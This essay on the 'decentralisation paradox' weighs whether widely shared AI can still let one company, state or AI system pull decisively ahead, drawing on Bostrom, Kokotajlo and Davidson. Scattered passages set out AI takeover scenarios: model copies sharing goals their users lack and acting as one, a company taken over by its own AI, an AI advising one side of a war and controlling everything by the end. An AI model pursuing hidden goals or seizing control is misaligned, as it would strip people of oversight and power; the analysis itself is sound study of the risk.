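# The decentralisation paradox in AI: why open, distributed access can still end with one system pulling ahead

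## What the claim says, and the terms needed to follow it

The decentralisation paradox is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence can become available to almost everyone and make them more capable, while one company, state or AI system still pulls far ahead of the rest. It is a reply to the common hope that if many people and countries have advanced AI, none of them will be able to dominate the others.

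The claim has three steps. First, access to AI spreads, because companies sell it worldwide and some give their models away. Second, those who gain access can do more. Third, the gap between the actor in front (the leader) and the one behind it (the follower) can still grow, because the leader uses the same technology and may gain more from it. Few people dispute the first two steps, so the disagreement is over the third. Someone can accept the third step without predicting that one actor will pull ahead, because it means only that wide access is not enough by itself to prevent this.

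An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies measure their AI by how many day-long engineering jobs it finishes each day. Every year, the follower reaches the level the leader had a year earlier.

| | Leader, jobs per day | Follower, jobs per day | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 4 |

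In two years the follower's output has grown sixfold, and the follower is no further behind in time than when it started. But the leader's output has gone from twice the follower's to four times. The ratio rises because the leader's growth speeds up, with its output tripling in the first year and quadrupling in the second. If the leader's output had doubled every year, it would have stayed at twice the follower's.

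People who say that "the gap" is growing or shrinking may therefore mean different quantities. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and it is one year throughout the table. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, and it can grow while the lag stays constant.

Lags are much easier to measure than ratios of ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on an index of test results where the leader has 368 points and a rival has 337, but that does not mean the leader can do nine per cent more work. A ratio needs a scale with real units, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. The software organisation Mozilla uses that scale in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), where a lag of about 4.4 months means the leader can finish tasks 1.74 times as long.

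### A new name for an older argument

"Decentralisation paradox" is not an established term, and similar phrases mean other things elsewhere. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) uses "centralization paradox" for a problem in the governance of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Anyone may join the process that sets the technical standard the paper studies, but a few people with the time and reputation to stay involved decide which proposals are ready and which objections count.

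"Decentralised" has no single meaning. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) gives the example of federated learning, a method in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Machine-learning researchers often call it decentralised, though a central server may coordinate the training. A classic scheme for describing networks would class that arrangement as centralised. In the argument about AI and dominance, the word is used even more loosely, usually to mean that many separate actors have advanced AI, however their systems are connected.

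The worry goes back at least two decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a "singleton", a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers, according to Bostrom (2005) in *What is a Singleton?*, include the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to create a singleton. Five years later, Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff is gradual progress in AI, as opposed to a sudden jump, so the title expresses much of the paradox, which is that even when progress is slow enough for others to join in, they may still fall behind.

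### Access, capability, position and power

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between four different things.

Access is the ability to use a technology, and it comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and pass a check. So two customers can use the same underlying model but have rather different tools.

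Absolute capability is what an actor can do, measured against its own past. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. The diagnosis is just as useful to them even though some laboratory has a better model.

Relative position is what an actor can do compared with others at the same moment. It matters little to the farmer but a great deal to a bank whose attackers may have stronger AI than its security staff. Wherever people compete for the same thing, or one side attacks and the other defends, an actor can gain absolute capability and still lose relative position.

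Power over others is the ability to get one's way against their will. A lead in capability can bring such power but does not have to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who argues that such disempowerment will happen has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paradox itself is therefore only a claim about relative position. Predicting domination takes a further argument, which some people reject even though they accept the paradox.

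### Open models, closed models and the frontier

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, or not at all.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can study the model or rebuild it. Very few strong models qualify. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some licences also add conditions. Lambert cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their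 revenue passes $20 million. A user who downloads the weights gets a finished model and the right to alter it, but usually not the means to build the next one.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, while the private frontier also includes those that laboratories have not released. Most published comparisons, including Raschka's, cover public models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory uses its best model for its own research for six months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the released version is nine months behind the laboratory.

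Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, through sale, imitation, publication, leaks, theft or the movement of staff. Hoarding is a developer's policy of keeping discoveries for its own use. A company can do both at once, for example by selling its current model while keeping the next one for internal use.

### How large a lead would be decisive

In *Superintelligence* Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The level required changes over time. As the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This gives some support to the hope for decentralisation, since AI that improves everyone's defences also increases the lead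 an aspiring ruler would need.

A leader can fall short of that bar and still matter a great deal. In a winner-take-most outcome, one actor holds most of the capability, income or power, though others survive. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for a process more gradual than conquest, in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until a follower cannot restore the balance through policy or competition. Catastrophe can also occur without domination, as it would if an attacker destroyed both its victims and itself.

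### Three possible winners

The winner could be a company, a state or an AI system outside human control, and an argument about one of them may not apply to another.

Companies benefit from commercial feedback. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which more data leads to better models, better models attract more users, and those users generate more data. But a company operates under the law of a government that can tax it, break it up or, as the same survey suggests might happen in an international race, nationalise it. A state could therefore end up with the company's technical advantage.

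A state already has police and an army, and can add AI surveillance and automated administration. Other states and its own population hold it back, but no competition authority has power over it. So while easy switching between AI providers is good evidence against a lasting commercial monopoly, it has little bearing on whether a government could entrench itself.

The winner could also be an AI system itself, since copies of one model can run in thousands of places at once. Suppose that most of the world's companies and ministries use the same model. Access would then be highly decentralised. But if the copies shared goals that their users did not, and could act together, they would in effect be a single actor, and wide access would have helped it spread. Whether AI systems would behave this way is a separate and much disputed question. A company or a government, the other two kinds of winner,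 could dominate even with AI that does exactly what its operators want.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest public models are closed and American, while the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag varies by subject, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one for cybersecurity. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. In November,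 Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. How far Chinese laboratories' private models trail these models matters more for the paradox, but is much harder to know.

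### Who holds what, and where they part

Some people think that a small lead in AI compounds through AI research automation, which means using AI systems to improve AI systems. On this view, the further ahead the leader is, the faster it improves, until a head start of months becomes dominance. In RAND's version, the lead compounds through the economy, by deployment and reinvestment.

Others think the technology spreads too fast for one system to pull ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are rapidly becoming interchangeable goods, and reports that the American lead over China, once an estimated 12 to 14 months, has shrunk to two or three. If that is right, winner-take-all is the wrong assumption to base a strategy on.

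Some supporters of open models want to keep power balanced by making strong AI widely available. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Lambert also lists scientific progress and commercial interest as motives for favouring open models.

Their opponents want to keep the strongest models in few hands, because a model that anyone can download is also available to anyone who wants to build a weapon with it. According to Mills, some people now see keeping frontier models inside the top companies as a solution, with outsiders getting access through particular products.

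Much of the disagreement between these camps is about facts. They differ on whether automated research will make progress accelerate, which determines whether a constant lag is harmless (see the table above), and on how quickly discoveries spread beyond the lab that made them. They also differ on how useful a downloaded model is to someone with little compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). They make different guesses about whether rivals and governments would notice a runaway leader in time and be able to stop it.

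Better measurements could settle only some of this. Someone who most fears a small group engineering a pandemic will accept more concentration than someone who most fears a ruler nobody can remove, even if the two agree on every lag and growth rate.

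## The case that a small technical lead can become dominance

The earliest form of this case relies on a sudden jump in AI capability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a project's lead over its nearest rival with the time the project would need to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. In six Cold War technology races, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, the slower superpower trailed by one month to five years. If the transition to superhuman AI takes only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second has begun.

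A slower transition can end the same way if most of the progress comes late. In Bostrom's example, the transition takes a year, and the leader enters it six months before the follower. A project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower reaches the crossover in month 15, so the leader has three months before then to disable the follower's project.

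In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one project might outdo everyone else put together, because humanity's combined research ability is much smaller than one would expect from its population. Most people are not scientists, and those who are duplicate one another's work and share ideas slowly, by talking. A human brain also performs at most about a hundred sequential steps per second. Yudkowsky therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to improving AI.

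In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against such a jump. He pointed out that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will probably build it earlier. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would also transform the economy and warfare. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world full of systems almost as good. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

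AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological jumps low, so the history of technology mostly supports Christiano. Yudkowsky argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that an earlier system can contain nearly all the ideas behind a later one but have hardly any of its effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers will be.

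In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. To show how far a team would have to go, he said that one with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output.

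### Dominance without a sudden jump

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) matters more for the decentralisation paradox, because it accepts most of Christiano's picture. It starts from Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Progress would be continuous, and many projects would share it through trade and theft. Even so, Kokotajlo put the chance at 30 per cent or more that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world, whether or not it then did so.

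Kokotajlo imagined countries from different years fighting each other, with Elo ratings like those of chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would outrank the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane facing planes 30 years older could keep shooting them down until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A great power of the industrial era that was 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have ruled them.

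This is the loosest part of the essay, and Kokotajlo admitted he is not a historian. Readers objected that the German army of 1939, fighting in 1910, would have run out of fuel and ammunition because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. They also cited Afghanistan, which the United States invaded in 2001. Its opponents' serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had ended in 1989, but the United States still failed politically. A 30-year lead in weapons wins battles but does not guarantee control of a country, let alone the world.

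If progress runs 10 times faster than it did in the industrial era, three years bring as much change as 30 years did then. At 100 times faster, the same change takes less than four months. Leads of that size are common between technology projects. So a company that is a year or two ahead, which looks unremarkable today, might have a decisive lead once progress speeds up.

People often told Kokotajlo that one project could stay far ahead of a world that was also speeding up only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which research projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the published ideas as well as its own hoard.

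Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, while the leader finds 10 a year and the follower finds 8, and both keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 500 ideas, of which 450 are public, and the follower can use 490. The leader has made fewer than one in ten of the discoveries, yet nobody else can use as many. Rivals cannot get ahead through work they publish, because the leader can read it too. If having more ideas makes research faster, as Kokotajlo thought it would, the gap widens further.

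Hoarded research is only useful while it stays secret and somebody pays for it. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He also noted that AI companies already went years without a profit. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

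Kokotajlo ended with a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet". They get enormous investments, or governments nationalise them and give them all the money they need, and they stop publishing while still reading everyone else's research. The leader is a year ahead of the next project. Leaks, spies and sales then cut the lead to six months, but by that time progress is so fast that he equated six months with an industrial-era lead of 15 to 150 years. By the essay's own multipliers, six months at 10 to 100 times the old speed is worth only 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

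### A lead in ideas is not a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which none of the essay's many critics had caught. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), whose title abbreviates "decisive strategic advantage", explains that the essay had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts the ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the lag, which counts time. The two are connected by a division:

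lag in years = ideas by which the leader is ahead ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

When everyone's research speeds up, rivals lag the leader by less time, even if the leader has kept all its secrets. If the leader has 30 secret ideas, for example, rivals need less time to discover those 30 for themselves.

| | Follower gains 10 ideas a year | Follower gains 100 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lag produced by 30 hoarded ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years (about 4 months) |
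| Lag equivalent to 30 industrial-era years | 30 years | 3 years |
| Hoarded ideas needed for that lag | 300 | 300 |

The 2019 essay shortened the lead a project needs when progress speeds up, but not the lead it has. Once both are shortened, the leader is no closer to dominance, because at either speed it has a lead of 30 ideas and needs a lead of 300. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

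He explained the point with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a motorway ramp. The second car enters three seconds after the first, and each speeds up by three metres per second every second. Five seconds after the first car sets off, they are about 32 metres apart, and after ten seconds about 77 metres. But the second car still passes every point on the ramp three seconds after the first. The same happens when all projects hoard all their ideas. The follower repeats the leader's history after a fixed delay, so the leader gets further ahead in ideas while the time lag stays the same.

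In reality, projects do not keep all their ideas secret. Kokotajlo therefore imagined a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets 90 per cent from public research. It is as if 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration came from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the second car is soon far fewer seconds behind. A published discovery helps the follower as soon as it helps the leader, so the follower does not have to wait until it reaches the same point in its own research.

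Suppose the leading laboratory in the earlier example starts with 30 more ideas than the follower, which gains 10 a year, so the lag is three years. Research then accelerates until the leader gains 100 ideas a year (90 public and 10 of its own) and the follower gains 98 (90 public and 8 of its own). After three years at this pace, the leader's advantage has grown to 36 ideas, but the follower can now gain that many in about four and a half months, so the lag is much shorter. At two extra ideas a year, the leader would need 135 years to extend its lead from 30 ideas to 300.

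### Why the same lag can matter more

The correction does not mean that faster progress is always good for followers. It shows that the lag shrinks if the leader's stock of secret ideas stays about the same size. If the lag itself stays the same, faster progress helps the leader. When capability doubles at regular intervals, the rule is:

capability ratio = 2 raised to the power (lag ÷ doubling time)

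| Time in which capability doubles | Capability ratio with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 16 |

The follower is four months behind in every row. This is a modest handicap if capability doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, the leader can do 16 times as much as the follower, who would have to cut the lag to one month to bring the ratio down to 2. Mozilla's figures for open models, which lag by 4.4 months, imply that the length of tasks doubles about every five and a half months. If it doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 1.74 to about 21.

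As with the two companies whose yearly output was compared earlier, the ratio between leader and follower keeps rising only while the growth rate does. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, the growth rate rises without limit. An AI that has been doubling in capability every 18 months reaches the crossover, doubles again in only 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover is a thousand times as capable as it was then. A follower six months behind on the same curve would by then be not quite four times as capable as it was at its own crossover, so the leader would be more than 250 times as capable as the follower. Real systems would depart from this curve as they approached physical limits, if not sooner.

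Kokotajlo's correction and the table above differ on whether acceleration helps the leader or the follower only because they hold different things fixed. Suppose that each new idea makes an AI one per cent more capable, and that the leader is 30 ideas, or three years, ahead. The leader is then about 1.35 times as capable as the follower. If research becomes ten times faster and the lead stays at 30 ideas, the ratio stays at 1.35 and the lag falls to about four months. If something keeps the lag at three years instead, the lead grows to 300 ideas and the leader becomes about 20 times as capable as the follower.

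The effect of faster research on a follower depends on why it is behind. If it has not yet made or read certain discoveries, faster research will let it catch up sooner. If it is waiting for a power station, a chip factory or an export licence, AI may do little to shorten the delay for some time. The gap in capability then widens as research accelerates, even though the delay is no longer than before.

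### What is left of the argument

Kokotajlo called the original argument wrong and advised against including the essay in a selection of the best posts of 2019. One reader thought this too harsh, since a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but he thought the corrected reasoning supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a strong automatic force works against dominance to the extent that many actors share in the progress. The remaining case for dominance is a list of conditions under which that force might be too weak.

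One condition is that a single actor produces a large share of all progress, so that more of the leader's acceleration comes from its own work and less from progress that everyone shares. Kokotajlo's review suggests that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. He offered no calculation, but the example of the two laboratories allows a rough one. It assumes that the follower always finds 80 per cent as many ideas of its own as the leader does, and that the old pace was 10 ideas a year, so 100 and 1,000 ideas a year correspond to Christiano's 10 and 100 times faster.

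| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Ideas the leader gains per year | Growth of its lead per year | Time to go from 30 ideas ahead to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 135 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 13.5 years |
| 30% | 100 | 6 | 45 years |
| 30% | 1,000 | 60 | 4.5 years |

On these assumptions, a 30 per cent share leads to dominance within a takeoff of several years only at speeds near the top of Christiano's range. The calculations leave out how a larger hoard would speed up the leader's own research, which would shorten the times, and any leaks, which would lengthen them. They show why a company that makes a tenth of the discoveries is in a very different position from one that makes a third, but they are not a forecast.

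Whether a small lead grows also depends on how quickly the leader's discoveries leak. Suppose a follower gets everything the leader discovers, but a year late, because it takes a year to place an informant and make sense of what the informant sends. If the leader has 10 ideas a year, the follower is 10 ideas behind. At 100 a year it is 100 behind, and if each idea improves capability by one per cent, the leader goes from being 1.1 times as capable as the follower to 2.7 times. After finding his mistake, Kokotajlo still expected research to speed up more than spying, but he was no longer sure that the difference would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration. A laboratory that had replaced most of its staff with AI systems might also leak less, since rivals would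 have fewer people to hire or bribe.

The comparison with the wind also assumes that public ideas help everyone equally, which Bostrom gave a reason to doubt. A racing cyclist close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but one who drops too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a follower a little behind can copy what the leader does, while one far behind may lack the equipment or understanding to use even published results. If so, the force that Kokotajlo identified helps close rivals much more than distant ones, and two or three laboratories near the front could still leave everyone else behind.

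Hoarding also costs money, which was Christiano's main objection to the 2019 essay. A company that refuses to sell its discoveries earns less than competitors that sell theirs, so it can buy less compute. Investors could cover the loss in an ordinary economy, but if AI were making the economy grow extremely fast, they would soon be much poorer than people who had invested in companies with products. But a company can sell the use of a model and keep the method secret, as search engines do with their ranking algorithms. A government could also pay for a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

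The lead required also depends on who holds it. Kokotajlo took the 30-year figure from great powers, which already had a large part of the world's wealth and weapons before they pulled ahead. An AI company starts from a far smaller base and would presumably need a longer lead. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not accept this for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company that took over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective, rather than one at war with the United States. In most of the cases he had in mind, the company's own AI systems had already taken it over.

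The usual example of a small group defeating a large one is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men under Cortés, and later a similar band under Pizarro, defeated states of millions. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter that KatjaGrace hosted, other readers pointed out that European diseases were responsible for much of the Spanish victory and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thought the rebels made the comparison closer, because an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and controls everything by the end.

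## The case that the largest economy could outgrow all others

A country might also pull ahead because its economy starts out larger, without hoarding ideas or attacking anyone. Tom Davidson made this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025). He called his conclusions tentative and did not address whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

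### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 3 per cent a year for a century, each becomes about 19 times as large, so the American economy is still about eight times as large as the British one.

Davidson expects this pattern to end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. At present a growing economy can build more machines but cannot manufacture people to run them. With AGI it could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Richer economies also do more research, which raises productivity. Davidson thinks these two feedback loops together would make the growth rate keep rising, which is called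 superexponential growth.

History gives the idea some support. Davidson (2021) noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output had accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. One explanation is that extra output used to feed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, until richer families began having fewer children. If that is right, AI workers would restore the loop, because extra output could be used to create more of them.

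The 2025 essay illustrates such growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.1, a leader of size 1 starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and a follower of size 0.5 at 5 per cent.

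| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

The follower has nearly doubled its output and is still ten years behind the leader, but the leader now produces 99 per cent of their combined output. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 10 under this equation, so the equation cannot describe a real economy for long.

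A leader could become dominant under less extreme conditions. In another of Davidson's examples, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies later speed up until they double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that results of this kind are sensitive to small differences in how output scales with inputs. If doubling every machine and AI worker exactly doubles output, the growth rate stays constant and so do countries' shares. If it more than doubles output, the larger economy grows faster and its share rises. If it less than doubles output, growth slows as an economy expands, and the smaller one catches up. Davidson's argument therefore requires increasing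 returns as well as full automation.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation assumes that each country grows using only its own resources. But countries trade, and Davidson accepts that this makes the trading bloc the relevant unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded among themselves and excluded it, they would form the larger economy. Under the same equation, with world output set at 1, the American share would fall from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent in 12 years. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

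Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70 per cent. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half of world output. It shows that a new technology can greatly change a country's relative size, but not that it can take the leader past half.

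An alliance might start with a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, though the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output were doubling every year or faster, a period of slower growth might seem worth accepting for lasting dominance.

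This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and its production falls by two-thirds, while production in the rest of the world, which kept the chip machines, falls by one-third. The leader's share drops to 43 per cent, and it now falls behind.

### Copying, and why Davidson expects a lot of it

Davidson was most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader has to make discoveries, while others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer the results, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He thought that OpenAI had made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers.

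A government could try to stop its technology from spreading, but it would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both gain. Other German companies also learn something about how to make such robots, which reduces America's future share of the world economy. The seller has no reason to care about that, so unless the government intervenes, American companies will compete to make these sales and the technology will spread.

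Davidson expects them to, even if the United States has a large lead in AI, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. AI that can design a robot is worth much more to someone who can also build it. In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to make new machines in existing German factories. The first advanced robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. Davidson leaves open that American companies might still take most of the profit, buy up the factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy their products.

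*Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that full automation would remove poorer countries' main source of catch-up growth. These countries catch up mainly by importing machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive, but this would not work if nobody needed those workers.

A technology can also spread to every country and still widen the gap between them. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, although the benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both. In the model in Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), the frontier economy grows faster and faster as automation gets cheaper. Other economies follow after a fixed lag, so the ratio between the frontier economy and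 the others also rises.

### Would the winning bloc hold together?

Davidson's last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. If 100 people each control 1 per cent of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who foresees this might prefer that no bloc form at all.

He doubts that this would stop a determined bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other answers more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a similar reason to break away. And if the winner is a single country, its government can keep half the economy from leaving.

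Forethought's essay concludes that the leading AI country, either the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. Davidson thinks the most likely form is an American-led bloc that extends its existing controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. He also considers a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, because it could forbid trades that a democracy would allow. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States or its bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

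Even that share might not amount to domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still cannot impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay had left this out.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

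A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody has claimed. The high seas are one example, but Davidson was mainly thinking of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could in principle have an economy far larger than everyone else's put together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists seizing such resources and keeping others away among the things the first project to build superintelligence might do.

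It is unclear whether the race for space would give the leader any advantage beyond the one it already has from its size. If a country with 60 per cent of world output can claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, its share of output stays the same. Other countries would have good reason to resist a larger claim. Davidson thought the first to arrive might have an advantage, or the leader might persuade the others that it would respect their sovereignty, but he did not try to settle the question.

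The argument works better as an explanation of how a temporary lead becomes permanent. A leader with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up technologically. But if the leader had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system by then, they would still have far fewer resources.

The share of resources the largest economy could claim depends on its lead when the claiming starts. Suppose two countries each take resources in proportion to their output. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader four times the follower's output and 80 per cent of the resources. If output doubles every month, a six-month lead gives it 64 times the output and more than 98 per cent of the resources.

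### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asked whether one company could outgrow the world, and found it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's computing power or lobbying for rules that held its rivals back. Since AI would by then do nearly all mental work, the company would control nearly all of that work.

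The company would still need factories and machines. Davidson put the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If its robots and factories could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $1.7 trillion.

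Davidson later thought he had started his calculation at too early a point. A company might first go through a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI without needing more chips, and only then start building robots, with far more capable AI to design them. In his most plausible version, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double in number every month at first and faster later. Monthly doubling alone would give it only $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, its capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson still thought it would probably not manage this.

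A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse any sale that would help others copy it. But its government can watch what it does and take control of it, which is why *AGI and World Government* considers a company less likely to end up ruling than a project led by governments.

### Kokotajlo's case for a small country

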